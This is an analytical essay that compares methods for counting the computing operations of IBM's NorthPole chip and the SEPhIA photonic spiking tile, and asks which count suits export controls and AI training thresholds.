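IBM's researchers could not measure GPU power at each batch size, so they assumed the H100 drew 700 watts throughout, which they concede may understate the H100's efficiency. NorthPole still has a real advantage, because the L4, the GPU that came closest to it on energy, took 47 times as long per token. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's performance mainly to the speed of its on-chip memory and secondarily to lower precision, neither of which depends on spikes.

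### A clocked digital chip

The slides for *IBM NorthPole Neural Inference Machine* (Modha, Akopyan and colleagues, 2023) describe the cores' operation as "fully prescheduled", with no branching that depends on the data. The cores follow the same schedule whatever the data values, including zero, which is the opposite of event-driven computing. A clock signal keeps the cores in step, and *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Akopyan, 2024) lists the clock's hand-designed wiring among the chip's main challenges. Only the buffer that holds inputs and outputs responds to data as they arrive.

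The Next Platform, a trade publication, concluded that NorthPole's cores do plain vector and matrix arithmetic and don't imitate synapses at all. The chip is easy to mistake for a spiking one because IBM calls it brain-inspired and it followed TrueNorth, which does use spikes. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) lists NorthPole among spiking chips.

Kashif and colleagues also estimate, from "synaptic events", that NorthPole needed about 100 times fewer operations than the H100. But NorthPole has no synaptic events to count, and both chips ran the same model. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 6 billion operations on either chip. NorthPole saves energy on each operation and on moving data, rather than by doing fewer operations.

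Chips that really are event-driven skip some work, but engineers can count the rest. *NeuroBench* (2023), a benchmark on which Kashif and colleagues build their proposals, defines three counts of a network's synaptic operations. One includes every connection, while the other two leave out zeros and separate MACs from the simple additions that spikes require. These counts assume a digital chip that works in time steps, so they don't settle how to count operations on analogue hardware.

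### NorthPole's export score

IBM's figures are enough to calculate TPP, the US export score that multiplies speed by bit length. Each of the 256 cores performs 2,048 operations per clock cycle at 8 bits. Akopyan, Risk and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor*, ran the chip at up to 400 megahertz, which gives

256 × 2,048 × 400 million ≈ 209.7 trillion operations per second

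209.7 × 8 ≈ 1,678

The score is the same at 4 and 2 bits, because the speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The die measures 795 square millimetres, so the performance density is about 2.1. Entry 3A090 covers a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 only if its density is at least 3.2, so it doesn't cover NorthPole.

| Assumption | TPP | Performance density | Covered by 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
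| Speed implied by IBM's 288-card rack | 1,597 | 2.0 | No |
| Matrix units at 400 MHz | 1,678 | 2.1 | No |
| Matrix units plus 16-bit vector units | 2,097 | 2.6 | No |
| Matrix units, if IBM counts a MAC as one operation | 3,355 | 4.2 | Yes, if for data centres |

The rack figure of 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for 288 cards comes from *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025). It implies a clock of about 381 megahertz.

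The last row matters more. Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware* attributes the 2,048 operations to 2,048 separate processing elements. If each performed a full MAC per cycle, the score would double. But IBM probably counts a MAC as two operations, since it credits the 128-lane vector unit in each core with 256 operations per cycle, or two per lane. An exporter would still need IBM to confirm this, because the answer would determine whether the control applies.

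The exporter would also have to decide whether NorthPole is a data-centre chip. DeBole and colleagues propose their rack for data centres, but Akopyan, Risk and colleagues built a rugged version for aerospace and defence. In June 2026, Modha announced that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested the processor in flight.

Calling a chip neuromorphic does not change its score. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. A CPU that exceeded the performance thresholds would need a licence, whatever BIS had intended. NorthPole is outside the control because it is fairly slow, with about a tenth of the H100's TPP, not because it lacks a digital processing unit.

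### The training took place elsewhere

NorthPole can't help a developer avoid a training threshold either, because it can't train. IBM's own description, which Neural Loop quotes, is that the chip "does not support training". The researchers based the benchmark model on the design of an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, cut it from 36 layers to 14, and trained it from scratch in 16-bit floating point on a trillion tokens of program code. They then trained it on another 8.5 billion tokens to restore the accuracy it had lost at low precision. By the usual estimate, the total is

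6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.0085 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

or about 1/550 of the EU's threshold.

For the 2025 rack, DeBole and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to NorthPole by training it on eight H100s for up to two weeks. They used 128,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 17 billion tokens and 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This would count as fine-tuning under California's threshold.

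Kashif and colleagues are right that FLOP rules don't capture efficiency gains like NorthPole's. But a training threshold isn't meant to measure how efficiently a finished model runs, and it wouldn't capture the gains from a more efficient GPU either.

### When learning never stops

Continuous learning is a much better argument against training thresholds, although NorthPole is again the wrong example. Kashif and colleagues cite the IBM study when they describe systems that update themselves in real time, but NorthPole's weights stay fixed once the host has loaded them. Intel's Loihi 2, a digital spiking chip, is a valid example. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a spiking network adapted to the chip so that it could keep learning while in use.

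An analogue chip could be built to learn from a camera or microphone, whose signals would drive its neurons while a rule based on spike timing adjusted the weights. If the chip left the factory with random weights and learned everything from its surroundings, it would have no separate training run to count. Its training total would be zero on the day of sale and would rise for as long as the chip was switched on. Each copy would learn different things, so regulators would have to decide whether to count a million chips as one model or as a million models. The analogue circuits would also keep no record of their operations.

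Only the missing record is specific to the hardware, since a developer could also keep training a model on GPUs while customers used it, and the end of training would be just as unclear. California's total could in principle include learning after release as a material change, and the European Commission could designate such a model without any count. Timing would still be a problem for both, because duties that apply before release depend on the developer knowing roughly what it is releasing.

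Regulators could at least estimate the scale. If a device with a billion weights learned from ten inputs per second, the six-operation rule would give about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. Reaching 10²⁵ in a year would take about 5 million such devices that pooled what they learned. Photonic chips could process inputs much faster, but their weights are slow to change. If a microring device with a billion weights updated after every input and each update took a microsecond, it would take about 53 years to reach 10²⁵. A single learning device is therefore unlikely to pass the threshold soon, and large fleets that share their learning deserve more attention.

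### Energy per inference

Kashif and colleagues propose that makers of chips for local devices publish the energy used per output on a standard benchmark. Their example is recognising a handwritten digit, which takes about 0.0025 millijoules on Loihi 2 and 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs at similar accuracy.

A regulator could use this figure to estimate how much energy someone would need to run a model, and whether the model could run on a battery. Multiplying the figure by a site's power supply also gives the site's maximum output. At NorthPole's 42 tokens per joule, a megawatt could yield at most 42 million tokens per second from the 3-billion-parameter model.

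However, energy use is a poor measure of what a model can do. A digit recogniser on Loihi 2 uses thousands of times less energy than one on a GPU, but it is no more or less dangerous. Low energy use can result from an efficient chip or a trivial model, and it doesn't indicate how much computation went into training.

The figure also depends heavily on the test conditions. In IBM's benchmark, the H100 used about 1.7 joules per token at a batch size of 1 and 0.2 at a batch size of 16, running the same model. The NorthPole figure covers only the cards. In the 2025 system, 84 cards and their six servers drew 10 kilowatts, or 119 watts per card, although a card alone typically uses less than 55 watts. A reporting rule would have to specify the model, its accuracy, the batch size and which equipment to include.

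### The share of weights changed

The other proposal is a weight-change ratio, which Kashif and colleagues define as

weights changed in a time window / total weights

They say many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a weight. A monitor would collect the flags after a set number of inferences and publish the ratio in a log. A steady value near zero would indicate a mostly frozen model, while a sudden rise could mean new learning or tampering. The owner wouldn't have to reveal the weights. A regulator could require the system to slow down or isolate a model that changed too much.

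This measure addresses continuous learning more directly than energy does. It could show an inspector whether a device still resembles the one that passed a safety test. NorthPole and SEPhIA would both report zero while running.

But the ratio doesn't measure the size or effect of a change. Moving every weight by a tiny amount gives a ratio of 1 and may barely change behaviour, while altering the right 0.1% of weights could change it a great deal. The flag is also the same whether a weight changed once or 500 times. In ordinary training, nearly every weight changes at each step, so the ratio would be close to 1 whether the run used 10²⁰ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

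A running total of weight updates would be more useful for a threshold. If a chip with a billion weights has a ratio of 1% for every thousand inferences, at least 10 million weights change in each window, which adds up to at least 10 billion updates over a million inferences. Multiplying this total by an agreed number of operations per update would give a rough minimum for the computation spent on learning. A counter that recorded every update, including repeated changes to the same weight, would give a better estimate.

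On analogue hardware, the flags could miss some changes, because a microring's weight shifts with temperature even when no learning rule has acted. A log could then show no change while the network's behaviour drifted. The log would also need a trustworthy recorder, which an analogue core can't provide by itself. In the Shanghai microring experiment, the desktop computer that set the heater voltages could have recorded every deliberate change. A chip that adjusted its own weights would need a digital circuit to record the changes.

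## One optical tile counted by six methods

One SEPhIA tile is small enough to count its operations by hand. It has 16 inputs, 256 weighting rings and eight neurons that can each fire about a billion times a second. Hejda and colleagues report the energy of each spike but no operation counts, so the counts below are calculated from their published design, except where another source is credited. The counts for this tile range from about 26 billion to 31 quadrillion operations per second.

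### Every ring at every step

A dense count assumes that all 16 inputs arrive at every step and that every ring weights one of them. At a billion steps per second, that gives

2 × 256 × 1 billion = 0.512 trillion operations per second

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) uses the same formula, 2 × N² × f, for photonic processors with N inputs, N outputs and f samples per second. To classify one image, the 640 rings in SEPhIA's whole two-layer network perform 22,400 MACs, or 44,800 operations, over 35 steps.

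These figures count rings, but SEPhIA uses two rings for each signed weight. Suppose one ring passes 70% of an input to the positive detector and its partner passes 30% to the negative one. The neuron receives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the input, which a digital chip would store as a single weight of 0.4. Counting connections instead of rings halves the tile's calculated speed to 0.256 trillion.

The counting method affects how designs compare. Hejda and colleagues mention an alternative ring with two outputs, which would halve the number of adjustable weights. A tile built that way could do much the same calculation, but a ring count would rate it half as fast. Counting modulators would overrate the PICoSNN design by Duan and colleagues, which spreads each 4-bit weight over four on-off modulators and adds a second array for negative weights, so eight modulators hold one signed weight. Counting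 connections treats all three designs alike and seems the better convention.

The step rate also needs a convention. The neurons' firing rate is a billion per second, but the simulated detectors respond up to 2.5 gigahertz. A maker who used the detector rate could advertise 1.28 trillion operations per second, although the neurons would fire no faster. Counting idle time lowers the figure. If a computer delivers one image per microsecond, the network works for 35 of every 1,000 nanoseconds, and each tile averages about 0.018 trillion operations per second.

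### Only where a spike arrives

*The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* defines a dense count, which includes every operation a network could perform, and two effective counts, which skip operations where the input or the weight is zero. Effective MACs are for inputs that can take many values, and effective accumulates, which are additions only, are for inputs that are either 0 or 1.

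A neuron with weights 0.5, 0, −0.3 and 0.8 and inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1 has a dense count of four MACs. The second weight and the third input are zero, so the effective count is two additions. If the active inputs were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 instead, the effective count would be two MACs. NeuroBench counts additions and MACs separately because a digital circuit needs more energy to multiply than to add.

If one input in five spikes at each step, SEPhIA's network performs 4,480 additions per image instead of 44,800 operations. Skipping silent inputs cuts the count by a factor of five, and dropping the multiplications halves it again. Counting each signed weight once lowers the total to 2,240. With the same share of inputs spiking, one tile performs 25.6 billion additions per second.

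The figure of one in five is an assumption. Larger input numbers produce more spikes, so one image can cause more operations than another on the same chip. In one example from Hejda and colleagues, the winning output neuron fired in 12 of the 35 steps, or about one in three. Anyone who wanted a low count could choose a test input that produces few spikes.

NeuroBench also leaves out neuron updates, because the resources they require depend on the circuit. The 20 neurons in SEPhIA's network make a total of 700 updates per image. If a digital chip needed three operations per update (one for the leak, one to add the input and one to compare the level with the threshold), the updates would take 2,100 operations, almost as many as the 2,240 additions.

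The distinction between event-based and dense counts can break down on analogue hardware, for which NeuroBench has not yet defined its measures. A silent SEPhIA input still lets through about 3% of its light, and the rings weight that light too. Strictly speaking, the inputs are then never zero, so the event-based count equals the dense one.

Even the brain's operation count depends on this choice. *Progress in neuromorphic photonics* (Ferreira de Lima, Shastri and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 10²⁰ MACs per second. It also describes the brain as having 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections and firing about once a second. Multiplying those figures gives 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second, a hundred thousand times fewer than the MAC estimate.

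### Bit length under noise

TPP, the US export score, multiplies speed by bit length. At the 4 bits that Hejda and colleagues require of the detector, the tile scores 0.512 × 4 = 2.05, and a single chip would need 2,344 tiles to reach the main threshold of 4,800. Counting signed weights once would double the number of tiles needed. The control wouldn't cover an all-analogue network, but the calculation shows how the formula scores noisy hardware.

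The simulated weights can take any value, so 4 bits describes what the detector must resolve, not how the chip stores a weight. Engineers can also measure precision. *Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing* (2026) defines it as

bits = log₂ (range of the measured output / standard deviation of the error)

At full laser power, the signal from one wavelength at SEPhIA's detector is about 32 times the noise floor, which gives 5 bits. When all 16 wavelengths arrive together, the signal range is 16 times as large but the noise grows only slightly, so the same detector appears to deliver 8.7 bits.

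| Source of the bit length | Bits | TPP of one tile | Tiles to reach 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required levels of light | 4 | 2.05 | 2,344 |
| Measured on one wavelength | 5 | 2.56 | 1,875 |
| 8-bit electronics that set the rings | 8 | 4.10 | 1,172 |
| Measured on the sum of 16 wavelengths | 8.7 | 4.45 | About 1,080 |

A measured bit length is easy to manipulate. Halving the laser power lowers the single-wavelength figure by one bit and the score by a fifth, and the buyer could turn the power up again after delivery. A fixed number of bits for all analogue hardware, as in the 2022 version of the US rule, would prevent this.

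### Imitating the tile on a digital computer

Some researchers count the operations a digital computer would need to simulate their optics. The count depends on how much physical detail the simulation includes and how efficient its code is.

A bare simulation of the tile needs 256 MACs and a few operations per neuron, or about 540 operations per nanosecond. A more faithful one includes crosstalk. All 16 wavelengths pass 16 writing rings, and then 16 weighting rings on each of 16 branches:

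16 × 16 + 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,352 passages

Hejda and colleagues' formula for a ring takes about seven operations per passage, so the total is about 31,000 operations per nanosecond. But the weighting rings don't change during use, and the writing rings only switch between two states, so a programmer could calculate the rings' effects once, store them in a table and get the same result with about 800 operations per nanosecond.

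The neurons add equations of their own. Their circuit follows the adaptive exponential model, in which V is the internal level and w is the fatigue that builds up with each spike:

C × dV/dt = I − g(V − E) + gΔ × exp((V − V_T)/Δ) − w

τ × dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

I is the input current, and the other symbols are constants of the circuit. A computer solves such equations in small time steps. If the exponential takes ten operations, one step for one neuron takes about 25. Eight neurons then need about 200 operations per nanosecond with one-nanosecond steps, and about 200,000 with one-picosecond steps.

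Picosecond steps are reasonable because light stays in each ring for about 7 picoseconds. If the computer also recalculates every ring every picosecond, with the same seven operations per ring, the total rises to about 31 million operations per nanosecond.

| Simulation of one tile | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums and simple neurons | 0.54 |
| Crosstalk included, with stored tables | 0.8 |
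| Every ring recalculated each nanosecond | 31 |
| Neuron equations alone, one-picosecond steps | 200 |
| Every ring and neuron recalculated each picosecond | 31,000 |

A more detailed simulation would raise the figure further. The light oscillates about 229 trillion times a second, so simulating each wave at 20 steps per cycle would take 4.6 million steps per nanosecond at every point in the chip. Shortcuts lower the figure. Ferreira de Lima and colleagues say that fine time steps are a particular burden in simulating spiking networks, and describe how engineers avoid them by calculating only when a spike occurs.

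Physical systems always look fast by this measure, because nothing else can reproduce a system's behavior as efficiently as the system itself. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) calls this a "self-simulation advantage". It also warns that the operations performed by one kind of optical system are not well matched to those in modern neural networks. A correct simulation count can therefore consist largely of operations that no AI developer needs.

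### Counting the digital replacement instead

Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, propose replacing the optical part of a system instead of simulating it. They train ordinary digital networks in its place and count the operations of the one that performs as well as the optics.

The main test used an optical system that generates pictures of handwritten digits. A digital network turns random noise into a pattern of 32 × 32 values, which a display writes onto laser light. A trained mask reshapes the light, and a camera records the picture. The system's designers calculated that simulating the light takes 58.24 million FLOP per picture. Two small digital networks matched the simulated optics on a standard score for image quality, using 0.56 and 1.05 million FLOP per picture. Counting by simulation therefore gives 55 to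 104 times as many FLOP as the digital networks needed for the same job.

Hejda and colleagues' comparison allows a similar count for SEPhIA. Their sparse software network, which was slightly more accurate than SEPhIA, has 396 weights and needs 27,720 operations per image over 35 steps. The dense count for SEPhIA is 22,400 if each signed weight counts once. The two results are close, which is a good argument for counting signed weights this way.

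However, the software network is also a spiking one. A conventional network of similar shape could read the 32 numbers directly, without time steps, and would need only 576 MACs, or 1,152 operations. If it were as accurate, SEPhIA's functional count would fall by a factor of about 24. Hejda and colleagues compared their design only with spiking networks, so nobody has established that a conventional network would be as accurate.

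Ma and colleagues accept that the result depends on the task. That is fine for a research paper, which reports on a particular task, but it is a serious problem for an export rule, because a customs officer can't retrain networks for everything a chip might do. The method is more useful for testing a maker's claims. Ma and colleagues reviewed 31 recent papers that demonstrate optical systems by their task performance. Eleven derived speed or efficiency figures from the optical hardware, and one from a simulation of the optics. None of the 16 papers focused on computing isolated the optics' contribution in its claims.

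### A lens and its equivalent operations

A lens shows why simulation counts have no natural limit. Light passing through it undergoes a Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a picture down into wave patterns of different widths and directions. *Optical Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the lens takes the same time however much information the light carries.

The digital equivalent grows with the detail of the simulation. *Efficient Training for Optical Computing* (2025) gives the operation count for an image of N × N points as proportional to N² log N, using the fast Fourier transform, the standard shortcut. By a common estimate, an image of 1,000 × 1,000 points takes about 100 million operations, and one of 10,000 × 10,000 points takes 13 billion. There is no limit to how fine the simulated grid can be, even though a real lens conveys only limited detail.

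Using the shortcut is also a choice. Without it, a computer would connect each of the million points to every other. *Multi-channel Optical Vision Model* (2026) counts one multiplication of complex numbers, which describe the strength and phase of light, as six ordinary operations. The addition takes two more, so the full calculation takes 8 trillion operations, 80,000 times as many as the fast method.

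Light crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond. If each crossing counts as a new calculation of 100 million operations, a magnifying glass in sunlight performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is three times the capacity above which *A Narrow Path* would license or monitor a computing cluster.

### Counting at the speed of input and output

An obvious remedy is to count a calculation only when someone changes the input and reads the output. The magnifying glass in sunlight then counts as zero operations per second. With a display in front of it that changes 60 times a second and a camera behind it to read the output, the count is a modest 6 billion operations per second.

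This remedy stops makers from counting light that nobody uses, and it fits how these systems work. *Optical Convolutional Neural Networks* states that data transfer is the only limit on an optical co-processor's abilities. In *Multi-channel Optical Vision Model*, the optics of the machine as built perform 5.2 billion operations per pass at 60 passes per second, which is 0.313 TOPS. The paper also gives a theoretical figure of 1,369 TOPS under more favourable assumptions, including faster modulators.

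But the remedy limits only how often a calculation counts, and makers can still choose how many operations they count in each one. *Manifold partitioning induced sequential optical reasoning and decision framework for photonic computing* (2026) reports 2,539 TOPS for a system whose modulator also runs at 60 hertz. It counts 42.32 trillion operations per pass, which is exactly the number you get by connecting each of 4.6 million points to 4.6 million others and counting each connection as a MAC (two operations). Counting one MAC per point would give about 0.0006 TOPS.

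A rule therefore also needs a limit on the operations per pass, and the best candidate is the number of connections with adjustable weights, which is zero for a fixed lens. *TRON* (2026), which describes a network built around a large, fixed scattering matrix, presents its optical counts as "MAC-equivalent" rather than as literal floating-point operations. A regulator could go further and exclude fixed optics altogether, but this would undercount some machines because a well-chosen fixed transformation can be useful.

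For SEPhIA, the combined rule gives the dense count with each signed weight counted once. The count has to include the hidden layer, whose spikes never leave the chip, because the network would still receive 32 inputs and return four outputs per step if a designer inserted ten more layers between them. A spiking circuit that feeds its output back to its own input could also run for thousands of steps on one external signal, yet be counted as a single pass under the remedy. For such circuits, the neurons' maximum firing rate is a safer measure than the input rate.

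### Parameters and training data

Under the EU's architecture-based method, SEPhIA's 640 ring settings and 15 passes through 21,760 images give

6 × 640 × 21,760 × 15 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ operations

if each image counts as one piece of data. Counting each of the 35 time steps as a full pass gives about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ instead. Cutting the same signal into 70 shorter steps would double the result, though the model might learn nothing more. Halving the parameters to 320 signed weights would halve it.

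The formula also omits the extra arithmetic the training software did to simulate the hardware's rings, crosstalk and noise, which training an ordinary network of the same size wouldn't need. A threshold based on all training computation could include this arithmetic, even though it doesn't make the model larger.

Despite these problems, the formula is the only one of the six methods that would give the same result whether the model was trained on a GPU, a digital spiking chip or an optical processor. A regulator would need to add only one instruction for spiking networks, on whether a time step counts as a full pass.

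### Energy, time and cost

Inspectors can measure electricity without deciding what counts as an operation. A laser that is 15% efficient uses about 0.27 watts of electricity to produce a tile's 40 milliwatts of light.

Converting watts to operations requires a reference chip. *Metadevices that compute* lists the A100 at 0.78 TOPS per watt, based on its peak speed and rated power of 400 watts. At that ratio, 0.27 watts corresponds to 0.21 trillion operations per second, which is close to the dense count, though partly by luck. If the weighting rings need constant heating, at the power Tait and colleagues estimated for their network, the tile draws about 1.6 watts and the converted figure rises to 1.2 trillion, even though the tile does the same calculation.

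The converted figure also ignores idle time, because the laser never switches off.

Energy models for digital spiking chips don't solve this. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) describes one that estimates memory traffic from NeuroBench's counts, with four accesses per MAC and three per addition. SEPhIA's 4,480 additions would imply 13,440 accesses, but the optical network makes none during use because its weights stay in the rings.

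Running time is even easier to measure than energy, but it doesn't indicate a machine's size. A chip that nobody has built has no meaningful cost yet.

### One tile on the legal scales

The next table compares the counts with two limits, the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a cluster capacity of 10¹⁷ operations per second. SEPhIA can't train a model, so the years needed to reach the training threshold only illustrate the scale.

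| Method | Trillion operations per second | Tiles for 10¹⁷ per second | Years for one tile to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, every ring | 0.512 | 195,000 | 620,000 |
| Dense, signed weights once | 0.256 | 391,000 | 1.2 million |
| Additions only, one input in five active | 0.0256 | 3.9 million | 12 million |
| Electricity, converted at the A100's ratio | 0.21 | 480,000 | 1.5 million |
| Simulation, every nanosecond | 31 | 3,300 | 10,000 |
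| Simulation, every picosecond | 31,000 | 4 | 10 |

The highest figure is about 1.2 million times the lowest. No reasonable method makes a single tile a concern for regulators, but a large installation could be. 20,000 tiles perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second by the dense count, which is a tenth of the cluster limit, and six times that limit by the nanosecond simulation. Reaching the new US limit on remote computing, 12 million TPP, would take about 5.9 million tiles at 4 bits.

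Systems with equal counts can also differ in ability. Under the dense count, which includes every ring, 609 tiles match one A100, but together they hold about 78,000 signed weights. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold 20 billion weights at 16 bits and load new ones at any time.

### Which count suits which rule

A usable count should be checkable by an outsider, hard to manipulate, comparable with GPU figures and related to what the resulting AI system can do.

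| Method | Checkable | Hard to manipulate | Comparable with GPUs | Related to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense MACs | Yes, from the design file | Mostly, with fixed conventions | Yes | Loosely |
| Synaptic operations | Only with records of the spikes | No, depends on the input | Poorly | Loosely |
| TPP | Yes, apart from bit length | Only with a fixed bit length | Yes | Loosely |
| Simulation equivalent | No standard simulation exists | No | No | Hardly |
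| Parameters and data | Yes, from training records | Mostly | Yes | Best of the six |
| Energy, time or cost | Yes | Mostly | Poorly | Weakly |

For training thresholds, the formula based on parameters and data is the clear choice, because these thresholds concern the model, not the machine that trained it. Kashif and colleagues' objection about event-driven chips applies only to counts of what the hardware does. The formula works as long as a developer can say how large the model is and how much data it was trained on. It fails for a device that learns continuously from its surroundings and keeps no record.

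Regulators need a figure before anyone has used the chip, so they can't use any method that depends on a model or a workload. BIS already uses a dense theoretical peak for digital chips, and the same approach would work for optical ones with a few added conventions. The count would include each signed weight once, exclude fixed optics, use the fastest rate at which the chip can accept new inputs or its neurons can fire, and assign all analogue values the same bit length. A spiking chip would then score higher than its typical activity suggests. That seems acceptable for a control on capacity, because the buyer decides how busy the chip will be.

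Synaptic operation counts are still worth publishing because they help engineers choose between designs and show where a chip doesn't benefit when neurons don't spike. In Duan and colleagues' simulations, a digital chip that exploits sparse spikes was 3.1 times as energy-efficient as their optical design. But synaptic operation counts change with every picture, so they are a poor basis for a legal limit.

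Trackers usually want an upper bound on what a site could have computed. SEPhIA's constant laser power helps them find one, because an inspector who knows the number of tiles can work out from the electricity meter how long the lasers ran. Suppose a site declares 10,000 tiles, whose lasers draw about 2.7 kilowatts, and the meter shows that they ran for a full 30 days. If each signed weight is counted once, the tiles can have performed at most 6.6 × 10²¹ operations in that time. At that rate, the site would need about 124 years to reach 10²⁵.
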